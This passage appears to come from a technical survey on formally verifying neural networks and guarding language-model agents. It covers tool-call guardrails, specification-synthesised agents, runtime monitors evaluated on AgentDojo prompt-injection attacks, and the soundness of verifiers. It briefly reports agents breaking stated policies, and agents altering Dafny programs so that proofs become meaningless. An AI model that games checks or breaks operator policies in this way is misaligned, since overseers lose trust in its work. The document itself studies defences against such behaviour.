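Ladner and Althoff also propose a way to verify whole language models. An engineer would choose a box of possible values for the inputs to each block of layers, then prove that every block maps its box into the next block's box. Together, the proofs would cover the whole model, much as Ivanov and colleagues combined proofs about segments of a racetrack. If a block's output did not fit, the engineer could use more computation on it, enlarge the next box or retrain the block. So far the boxes do not fit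 together. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, for example, the regions Ladner and Althoff could verify were a fifth of the required size.

Pessimists expect end-to-end bounds on the largest models to remain too wide to rule anything out. Ladner and Althoff concede that enclosures carried through a whole model often become too loose to use. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) states that all existing verifiers fall far short of the scale of modern foundation models, the large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

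The bound given by the proven formula for the remainder R can quickly become vacuous. On the four-layer transformer with a perturbation of 0.005, it was 1.15 after one layer, 10.74 after two and 124.68 after three. If each of 12 layers multiplied the bound by ten, it would grow by a factor of a trillion. Current models are also far larger than GPT-2. GPT-3, from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many.

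The evidence suggests that useful proofs will not reach language models that already exist. Nobody has shown a sound, useful end-to-end bound even for GPT-2, and the hardness results rule out an exact method that is fast in every case. Those results still allow good bounds on models that developers design and train for verification, and *LipNeXt* obtained such bounds for image classifiers with more than a billion parameters. A language model designed this way would also need a requirement worth proving, which faster hardware or a better abstract domain would not provide.

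### Verifying a small part of a large model

Engineers who cannot verify a whole model can arrange the system so that safety depends on a part they can verify. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, do this for robots with a framework called FEARL. A large controller reads camera images and instructions in ordinary language, then passes a short list of numbers, called the context, to a safety module with two layers of 32 units. The module also receives readings from simple sensors, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and picks the final action.

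The last step of the controller forces each context number z to lie between −1 and 1. The verifier can therefore check the safety module for every possible context without analysing the controller. Suppose a module sets a robot's forward speed to

v = ReLU(0.5s − 0.5 + 0.2z),

where s is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. If s is at most 0.6, the expression inside the ReLU is at most 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0, so the robot stops moving forward whatever z is. The proof holds even if the controller misreads the image or misunderstands the instruction.

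In practice, training does not make the module safe everywhere, so Corsi, Kim and Fox turn on a guard only outside the regions they have certified as safe, as an earlier team led by Corsi did in Particle World. They tested FEARL on a simulated playground, an indoor robot that follows spoken-style instructions and a four-legged outdoor robot. One version of the indoor robot used SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into actions. With the guard, there were no safety violations in any environment, and the guard overrode few actions. They also moved the indoor controller from simulation to a real robot without retraining it.

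The guarantee is probabilistic, because their verifier, ε-ProVe, finds the safe regions partly by sampling. With a chosen confidence, at most a share ρ of the certified region is unsafe. This share refers to volume, and a robot may spend much of its time in a small part of that volume. Suppose ρ is 0.1%, the certified region covers 90% of the inputs, and the robot visits some states up to 50 times as often as a uniform distribution would. The bound on the rate of violations is then

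0.001 × 50 × 0.9 = 4.5%.

A sound verifier could remove this uncertainty for any region where its proof succeeds. The module has only 64 hidden units, but the context can add as many as 128 inputs, so splitting the input ranges takes a lot of computation.

The design also requires that simple sensors can detect the danger. A distance reading is enough to avoid a wall, but not to tell whether a bottle contains water or acid. If only the large controller can recognise the hazard, the safety module receives its judgement through the context. A proof that covers every context does not show that this judgement is right.

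## Whether synthesised guards can constrain language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then carries out the answer. The model itself produces only text. It can change a booking, a bank balance or a medical record only through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with particular arguments. For example, the model in an airline's customer-service agent might request

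cancel_ticket(user = 17, ticket = 402).

A program can check a large model's function call before running it, because the function and its arguments have a fixed form, but nobody can usefully bound everything the model might write. The guards for physical controllers check steering commands in the same way.

Suppose the airline lets customers cancel only their own tickets, and only if they have not yet taken any flight of the trip. The guard looks up the ticket in the booking database and runs the call only if

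owner(402) = 17 and flights_taken(402) = 0.

Otherwise it returns an error message, and the model can try something else. Nothing the customer says can change this decision, because the guard never reads the conversation.

### Written rules and judge models

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such a check a symbolic guardrail because it applies written rules through ordinary program logic. Many developers instead use a second language model as a judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether to allow the next action. A judge can apply rules written in ordinary language, such as "do not offer medical opinions", but its decisions can be wrong or inconsistent. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, tested the judge model DynaGuard. On one airline task, it rejected 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it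 misapplied a rule about asking for confirmation. On another, it blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 12 runs and allowed it in two.

Hong and colleagues analysed the policies of three benchmarks to find out how many requirements written rules can enforce. τ²-bench simulates airline customer service, CAR-bench tests a voice assistant in a car, and MedAgentBench tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they generated one with language models. Written rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of these, simple measures were enough, such as comparing an argument with the database or asking the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue. The 33 requirements that written rules could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or judgements such as whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

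The next table shows how often agents without guards broke the enforceable rules, even though their instructions included the full policy. It also shows how the guards affected the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a violation, no guard | Success, no guard | Success, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
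| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Without guards, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of 50 further MedAgentBench tasks written to provoke violations. Hong and colleagues did not measure the rate with guards because it is zero by design: the guards reject every call that breaks one of these rules.

Success rose with guards in every comparison, although guards often reduce it for physical controllers. The increases on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, while those on τ²-bench, which had only 50 tasks, were not. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages help. The guard blocks a wrong call that would otherwise go through and make the task end badly, and the model learns from the error message which rule it was about to break and can look for a permitted alternative.

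### A program proved safe for every setting of the model

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) synthesises the whole agent program together with its guards, rather than adding a guard to an otherwise unchanged agent. A language model called the planner writes the program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

In one of their tasks, the agent receives a Dafny program and has to add annotations, such as loop invariants, that allow the verifier to prove it correct. Agents sometimes change the program itself, which makes the resulting proof worthless. The user therefore supplies a specification that must hold for every input: if the input program is valid Dafny, the output must also be valid Dafny and differ from the input only in its annotations. The user also supplies a reward, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the annotated program and 0 otherwise. SEVerA then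 works in four stages:

1. Ideation: the planner defines guarded model calls, each with its own contract, a program that writes the prompt, and a fallback program that uses no model. Dafny must prove that the fallback meets the contract.
2. Search: the planner writes an agent program out of guarded calls and ordinary functions. The program may not call a model directly.
3. Verification: Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the user's specification, relying only on the contracts of its parts. If the proof fails, the planner receives the failing paths and tries again, as in counterexample-guided synthesis.
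4. Learning: if the model's weights are accessible, training adjusts them to earn more reward and satisfy the contracts more often.

At each guarded call, the model gets up to five attempts. A checker tests every output against the contract and returns the first that passes. After a failure, the next prompt lists the conditions the output broke. If all five attempts fail, the fallback supplies the output. In the annotation task, the fallback returns the original program unchanged, which meets the specification but usually earns no reward.

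Every output therefore either passed the check or came from a fallback with a proof. This holds for all inputs and all values of the model's weights, so training cannot break the contract. The verifier does not need to analyse the model, just as FEARL's verifier could ignore the robot's large controller.

A task with numbers shows how the contracts combine into a proof about the whole program. The agent has to recover an unknown function f from noisy data, and the user knows that for x ≥ 0

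f(x) ≥ x^0.8 if x ≤ 1

f(x) ≥ √x if x ≥ 1.

The planner defines a guarded call to a small neural network whose contract keeps the result between two stated limits. If the network's output falls outside them, the fallback moves it to the nearer limit. One candidate program is ax + b, with both numbers between 0 and 1. Dafny rejects it, since a = b = 0 breaks the specification. Another is

f(x) = a·x^d, with 1 ≤ a ≤ 1.5 and 0.5 ≤ d ≤ 0.8.

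For x up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so x^d ≥ x^0.8. For x above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger power, so x^d ≥ √x. Multiplying the left side by a, which is at least 1, preserves both inequalities. The proof therefore covers every a and d the networks could return, so learning can use any of these values. It produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true function √(1.23x).

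Banerjee and colleagues found a verified program for 33 of 35 such functions. They also tested SEVerA on annotating Dafny programs, on τ²-bench, and on GSM-Symbolic, where a model must turn school mathematics problems into formulas. The table gives success rates, with violation rates in brackets. The last column gives the share of cases in which a fallback produced the final output.

| Task | Model alone | Best earlier method | SEVerA | Fallback used |
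|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 97.0% (0%) | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 89.1% (0%) | 7.9% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 53.6% (0%) | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 52.6% (0%) | 21.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | 66.0% (0%) | 2.1% |

The Dafny tasks used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Only GSM-Symbolic involved training a language model, and the training raised success from 53.2% to 66.0%. Training was not possible for the Dafny tasks because the model's weights were inaccessible, and it would have been too expensive on the long τ²-bench conversations.

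On τ²-bench, the specification requires every tool call to pass a checker from Agent-C, an earlier guard that enforces rules about the order of calls. Agent-C is also the earlier method in the two τ²-bench rows, and neither it nor SEVerA had any violations. SEVerA had a higher success rate, but the evidence for this advantage is weak. On the 38 airline test tasks, SEVerA succeeded in 20 and Agent-C in 15.

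Banerjee and colleagues also ran the search without the specification. On the airline tasks, success fell to 44.7% and violations occurred in 25.5% of cases. They conclude that the specification steers the search away from programs that take shortcuts. However, the planner in this comparison did not see the policy specification, so some of the difference may come from missing information rather than the lack of enforcement.

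The theorem guarantees compliance but not task success. On the airline tasks, the fallback produced the final output in more than a fifth of cases, and an agent that used only the fallback would have succeeded in 5.4%. The theorem assumes that the user's checkers and the stated properties of library functions are correct. The experiments also rely on Dafny's translation of the verified program into Python, which Banerjee and colleagues assume is sound.

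### Rules drafted from a manual

SEVerA's users have to supply the specification. Companies usually have a staff manual instead, and converting it into logic takes experts time. Zheng and colleagues had earlier proposed letting language models draft specifications, but they reported no measurements. Anand and colleagues report measurements for MENTOR, a guard that enforces rules a language model has drafted from such a manual.

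Their running example is a manual for business travel. Employees must check the distance before booking, may not fly less than 500 km, and may fly business class only if they have an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. For a given route, the drafted rules on the order of events include

(not book) W check

G(short → G not fly)

F booked.

The first formula forbids booking unless someone has already checked the distance. The second forbids flights after the distance turns out to be short, and the last requires a successful booking before the task ends. A separate rule covers the arguments of a call. If the class is "business", both conditions for business class must hold.

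Three language-model agents write these rules. A translator drafts them from the manual, and an evaluator invents sequences of tool calls and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program applies the rules to each sequence and compares the results with the labels. When they differ, the translator revises the rules or disputes the label. An orchestrator settles the remaining disagreements.

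MENTOR then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, as Alshiekh and colleagues did for the hot-water tank. Solving this game rules out unsafe calls and identifies the calls that bring the task closer to completion. If the model asks for a business-class ticket without an urgent reason, the guard blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy. A constraint solver finds the permitted arguments for the suggested call.

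Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five runs. On airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench, MENTOR raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, the share rose from 21% to 40% and from 23% to 26%, respectively. A small Llama model went from 0% to 76% on banking tasks. The size of some gains is uncertain because the tables give different figures for the unguarded agents. For one model on the same 47 tasks, one table gives 45% and another gives 28%.

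The guard applies its rules deterministically, but many tasks still failed with it on, partly because of the quality of the drafted rules. On one set of tasks, a small Qwen agent succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 drafted the rules, compared with 34% when a Claude Sonnet model drafted them.

The guard also depends on a language model while it runs, because requests and some tool results arrive as ordinary text and a labelling model has to convert them into facts such as "no urgent reason given". On one set of tasks, the same Qwen agent was correct in all three runs on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but on only 2% to 7% with several open models. A small model that Anand and colleagues trained for labelling reached 68%.

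### Predicting violations before they happen

A rule about a single call may trigger too late if danger builds up gradually. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a chosen threshold. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot goes to fetch a parcel, it has not yet broken the rule, but the risk is rising.

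ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In one example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is 16.85%.

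Suppose that in each minute away, the robot has a 20% chance of returning and finishing safely, a 70% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of reaching an unsafe state. The probability p that it finishes safely then satisfies

p = 0.2 + 0.7p,

so p is 2/3. With a threshold of 0.8, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the robot left.

For household agents, prompting the model to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion more. In driving simulations, the warnings preceded violations by up to 15.84 seconds at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

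ProbGuard's threshold provides statistical evidence but does not guarantee that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues can bound the error of the learned probabilities only for behaviour like that in the recorded runs. A new language model or different tasks could change the probabilities. ProbGuard's tests also did not cover agents that use office software.

### What the guarantee covers

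A guard with written rules guarantees that R(h, c) is true, where R is the rule, h is the recorded history and c is any call the guard has allowed. R, h and c each limit the guarantee.

The rule may be wrong. Suppose a model drafts the airline's rule so that it checks only whether the customer has taken the last flight of the trip. A customer who has flown out but not back could then cancel the whole ticket, and the guard would approve the cancellation without violating its specification. MENTOR's drafting loop could catch this mistake if the evaluator generates a test case with a half-used ticket and labels it correctly, but not if both models misread the manual in the same way. Anand and colleagues accept that agreement between the rules and the test cases does not prove the rules correct.

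Often there is no precise rule for a guard to enforce. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. They found no stated requirements in 61% of them. Another 24% had only goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, with no definition of "unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules for the agent as a whole. An engineer can write a rule for each tool an airline agent uses, because the list is short, but this is much harder for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

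The guarantee also covers only calls that pass through the guard. A check on cancel_ticket does not help if the agent has another tool that can edit the booking database directly. Restricting the tools can help even without a guard. In MedAgentBench, GPT-5 broke rules in 39% of tasks when it had general tools for sending web requests to the medical records system, and in 23% when it had eight specific tools instead.

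The history h must contain the facts the rule needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this by replaying recorded tool calls through a monitor, without running any agent. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action. The rule for deletions and cancellations is

G for every a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time.

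At least one rule raised an alarm on 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that receive malicious instructions, and on 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, another collection. But the rules also raised alarms on 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs overall and on 79.2% of its harmless banking runs.

These false alarms came from the AgentDojo records rather than from the logic. The records contain no approvals, so the condition on the right could never hold, and the rule flagged every destructive action. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls. Rules that used more of the history, such as where a payment's recipient came from, were better at separating attacks from normal use.

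The history must also be trustworthy. In their tests, when an attacker could influence the history, a simple check on where information came from missed almost all the runs it should have flagged. A stricter check, which ties each fact to the lookup that produced it, stopped this attack without missing other attacks or raising more false alarms. Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' version of the ticket ownership check, the model supplies the user's identity as an argument. The check would be stronger if the login system supplied it. Replaying old runs cannot show how a live agent would respond to being blocked.

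The guarantee does not cover free text, even if the rules and records are perfect. A guard can ensure that an email goes only to the customer's registered address, but no rule about types and arguments can establish that the message is truthful and reveals nothing confidential. Anand and colleagues exclude tasks that require conversation with people for this reason. For requirements such as truthfulness and confidentiality, Hong and colleagues recommend using judge models and deliberately assessing the remaining risk. An engineer can estimate a judge's error rate by sampling, but this again gives statistical evidence, not a proof.

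## Whether the verifier itself can be trusted

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Anyone can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but a verifier that reports "proved" usually returns nothing a user could check. A false "proved" is also the more dangerous error, because engineers may deploy an unsafe network without a guard.

### How a "proved" can be false

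The abstract transformer may be wrong. For an unstable ReLU with an input z between l and u, linear bounds use the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l). Suppose a developer forgets to subtract l in the numerator and uses uz/(u − l). In the two-input network of the earlier sections, both ReLUs receive inputs between −2 and 2, so the faulty rule gives

y ≤ ½a + ½b = x₁ ≤ 1.

The analysis would then "prove" that y never exceeds 1.5, although y is 2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

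The rule may also be correct but implemented incorrectly. A program can mix up two bounds, misread the specification file or lose a case in branch and bound.

Even a correct rule in correct code may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most proofs treat numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, while the deployed network typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Take a network with one hidden unit:

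h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216)

y = h − 16,777,216

A正 verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove a bound that the network exceeds when it runs on a computer. For example, a network might add 16,777,216 to its input x and then subtract it again to get the output y. In exact arithmetic y = x, so the verifier can prove that y never exceeds 1.6 for x from 0 to 1.5. But just above 16,777,216, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. At x = 1.5, the computer therefore rounds 16,777,217.5 to 16,777,218, and the network outputs 2.

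Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but rounding also affects ordinary ones. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the second denominator up from 16.00000286 to about 16.00000381, and the denominator therefore grows by a larger proportion than the numerator.

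The errors also depend on the order of the additions. Software libraries choose different orders to save time, and the ONNX file that a verifier reads does not specify which order to use. According to Manino and colleagues, the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs network verifiers produce.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 verifiers in the regular track of the 2026 annual verification competition returned at least one incorrect result.

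| Tool | Correct results | Incorrect results | Where most of the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | Sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Sentence classifiers |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | Networks that encode logic formulas |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Digits under realistic distortions |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generators |
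| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | Networks that encode logic formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had no recorded errors. The error counts combine false proofs with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, and the second kind is much less serious. Agate's developer, for instance, blames its errors on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the tool got no credit for any counterexample.

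The errors cost NeuralSAT third place. Had it answered "unknown" on those 94 instances, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the limits in the specification, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose the property is that the output y of the two-input network never exceeds 2, which is true. If the organisers tolerate an error of 0.0001 in the inputs, they would also accept x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, because y is then 2.0002.

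Since 2026, an input submitted as a counterexample has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that answered "proved" loses points. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still earns full points, but other tools are not penalised. Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points in borderline cases. The reference run also rounds its numbers, and Ladner and colleagues concede that the rule cannot settle these cases independently of the software used.

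The organisers still cannot penalise a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. On the CIFAR-100 images, by contrast, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN 127. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed nearly all images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 answers may all be right, but the competition counts them as correct only because nobody refuted them. Those answers also account for most of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of a perfect score.

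### Benchmarks with known answers

To catch false proofs, benchmark designers need properties that they know are false but that are hard for verifiers to refute. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, provides them by planting counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. The 2026 version has 60 properties of two networks built from standard operations.

α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 properties, but its one incorrect result put it behind Vibecheck, which found 39, proved 14 and made no errors. NeuralSAT also proved 14 but had eight incorrect results, which reduced its score to zero. No tool received credit for more than 14 proofs, so there is no sign here of false proofs that went unnoticed.

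Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic formulas into networks. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 formulas that some assignment of true and false satisfies and 50 that no assignment satisfies, so the right answer for each network is known in advance. The networks have to force every input to be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and they do so with the condition

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.

For x between 0 and 1, the left side equals x when x ≤ ½ and 1 − x when x > ½, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

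While extending this construction, Manino and colleagues found a mistake in the classic proof that verifying ReLU networks is as hard as solving such formulas. The proof used the condition

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

to keep x close to 0 or 1, but the condition also holds at x = ½, where the left side is zero. Their own condition repairs the proof, so the theorem stands. The mistake shows that a proof on paper, including one for an abstract transformer, can also be wrong.

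### Software verifiers on neural code in C

One way to account for rounding is to verify the code that computes the network instead of a mathematical description of it. General software verifiers already analyze 32-bit arithmetic in C programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property, and 450 of these are expected to hold.

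The researchers established most of these answers independently of any verifier. For functions with one input, they could try every 32-bit number. For other programs, they built the network so that the answer followed from its design. They took two groups of networks from the verification competition, and had to trust the competition's tools where a property was supposed to hold. Where the tools had reported violations, the researchers reran the counterexamples in C. For two of the 208 properties, none of the counterexamples still violated the property.

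Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False "safe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste time but do not certify an unsafe network. Only PeSCo declared unsafe programs safe. It did so for ten programs, all of them networks that encode logic formulas. Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, whose rounding depends on the math library. When the researchers supplied the code of one such library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on the affected programs disappeared, but most of the answers from CPAChecker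 and PeSCo were then wrong.

The verifiers also scale poorly. On the 296 programs that contain controllers trained by reinforcement learning, only CBMC reached any verdicts, and it did so for 80. These controllers have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units. Verifying the code therefore addresses the rounding problem in principle, but so far it works only for very small networks.

Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC, an established verifier they help develop, on the new benchmark and found a surge of wrong "safe" answers in the 2022 and 2023 versions. A faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops, caused the errors, and nobody noticed it until the first version of the benchmark came out. Incorrect answers then fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version, but ten appeared in 2025. The 2026 version had none but solved only half as many programs as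 the 2025 version.

### Sound rounding, proved rules and certificates

A verifier can allow for rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example with 16,777,216, the upper bound on the hidden unit becomes 16,777,218 and the bound on y becomes 2, so the analysis no longer "proves" the limit of 1.6. The verifier has to widen the bounds slightly more to cover every order in which the deployed software might add its terms. For a sum of 1,000 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the extra margin is about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. This doesn't affect the result when a property holds by a wide margin, but when the margin is small, the verifier may return "unknown" instead of a proof.

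The fastest verifiers use graphics processors, where rounding safely is harder. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness only for analyses run on CPUs.

A quick test can catch some faulty rules and bugs. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that every value lies within the computed bounds. This would expose the faulty ReLU rule as soon as a sample landed near x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The test can miss an error that affects only rare inputs, and ACT itself had ten incorrect results in the competition.

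A proof can rule out a wrong abstract transformer altogether. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, build on ConstraintFlow, a small language in which developers write a transformer as a few equations for the new bounds. A tool called ProveSound translates the soundness condition into a question for Z3, a general-purpose solver. For the faulty ReLU rule, the question would be whether there are numbers l < 0 < u and z between l and u such that

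ReLU(z) > uz/(u − l).

The solver could return l = −2, u = 2 and z = 2, where the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The correct line has no such counterexample, so the rule is sound for every range and every network.

Developers need this proof only once per rule, and it adds nothing to the running time of later analyses. It does not cover the compiler that turns the equations into an executable program, or the rounding in that program. Z3 also cannot handle functions such as the sigmoid, which involve exponentials.

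A proof certificate covers one answer instead of one rule. The verifier writes down the steps of its proof, and a much smaller program checks them. In the two-input network, branch and bound proved y ≤ 2 by splitting the inputs into three cases. In the case a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, where y = x₁ + x₂, the certificate only needs the step "add x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1". The checker confirms that the sum gives y ≤ 2, checks the other cases the same way, and confirms that the three cases cover every input. It doesn't have to search for good slopes or decide where to split, so it can be short enough for people to inspect.

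If the checker is correct, it will reject any false proof that a bug in the verifier produces. But the certificate grows with the number of cases. A proof with a million cases and 1,000 coefficients per case takes 8 gigabytes at 64 bits per coefficient. The checker should also use exact fractions, which are slower than floating-point arithmetic. Because finding violations is NP-complete, most computer scientists expect that some true properties have no short certificate. A certificate for the real-valued network also doesn't cover rounding errors in the deployed network unless the proof includes a margin for them.

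### Language models that write abstract transformers

An automatic soundness check also makes it possible to let an unreliable author propose the rules. Gu and colleagues use language models to write new transformers for ConstraintFlow, in a loop that resembles counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. A language model receives a description of the operation, the abstract domain and the language, along with two worked examples, and proposes several transformers.
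2. An ordinary program checks each proposal for errors such as missing brackets or undefined names. A second model repairs the faulty ones.
3. ProveSound tries to prove each repaired proposal sound. If it succeeds, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, a cost function measures how unsound each proposal is. The best one so far goes into the next prompt, together with its counterexamples.

One of their test cases is HardSigmoid, an activation function that is 0 up to x = −3, 1 from x = 3 onwards and x/6 + ½ in between. When the input range [l, u] extends beyond −3 and 3 on both sides, Llama 4 Maverick proposed the same line as both the lower and the upper bound:

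(x − l)/(u − l)

For inputs between −4 and 4, this line is x/8 + ½. At x = 3 it gives 0.875, but the function equals 1, so the upper bound is too low by 0.125. At x = −3, the lower bound is too high by the same amount.

The cost function samples points in each range where the proposal fails and measures how far the true output lies outside the bounds. It gives more weight to points where the function is steep and takes the largest weighted error. For this proposal, three failing ranges had costs of 0.0142, 0.0230 and 0.0190, so the overall cost was 0.0230. A sound transformer needs two different lines. For example,

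(x + 3)/(u + 3) ≤ HardSigmoid(x) ≤ (x − l)/(3 − l)

holds throughout the range.

Gu and colleagues prove that the loop reaches a sound transformer after finitely many steps if each step lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount. They set this amount to 0.0001, so a starting cost of 0.0230 allows at most 230 steps. But nothing guarantees that the language model will keep finding improvements of that size, and in practice the loop stops after a limited number of attempts.

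All four tested models found a sound transformer for HardSigmoid. GPT-5 needed no counterexamples, GPT-4o needed a few rounds of feedback, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed considerably more. For operations that already had a handwritten transformer, GPT-5's version proved robustness for the same share of images as the handwritten one, such as 95% on one network with the HardTanh activation function. For operations without a handwritten transformer, the share ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the network, with no baseline for comparison.

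The loop's guarantee comes from ProveSound, so it does not extend to functions that Z3 cannot handle. Gu and colleagues checked three of these functions by hand, namely sigmoid, ELU and GELU. Many language models use GELU as an activation function, and the description of its abstract transformer appears to contain an error. Gu and colleagues state that GELU never decreases, so they use its values at the two ends of the input range as the bounds on the output. But GELU falls from about −0.05 at x = −2 to about −0.17 at x = −0.75. For inputs between −2 and 1, the stated lower bound would be about −0.05, and a verifier could wrongly certify that the output never falls below −0.1.

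If the code follows the description, this transformer is unsound, and some of the properties proved with it may be false. The problem would not show up in the reported share of images verified, 94% to 100% on the GELU networks, because an unsound rule can prove more than a sound one.

### Vibecheck and the value of a clean record

Developers can also have a language model write an entire verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver with a branch-and-bound procedure that runs on graphics processors. It came second in both tracks of the 2026 competition. In the regular track, it had no incorrect results among more than 3,000 answers, while nnenum, an older tool from the same group, had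 58.

This record is good evidence that Vibecheck is useful, but weaker evidence that it is sound. A false proof can occur only when a property is violated, and Vibecheck found counterexamples to most of the violated properties before its proof methods were tested on them. The informative cases are the violated properties for which it found no counterexample. Comparing its results with α,β-CROWN's reveals at least 22, and Vibecheck left them unsettled instead of declaring a proof. If these were independent trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that Vibecheck wrongly "proves" fewer than about 13% of such properties.

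Agreement with other tools adds some support. α,β-CROWN proved about as many properties as Vibecheck on most benchmarks. But the two programs use similar methods and could make the same mistake, and neither can expose a false proof if both fail to find the counterexample. The developers could also test Vibecheck on the published benchmarks before submitting it, so its results are weaker evidence about other kinds of networks. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers and proposed some of its benchmarks, although the same rules for checking answers applied to every tool.

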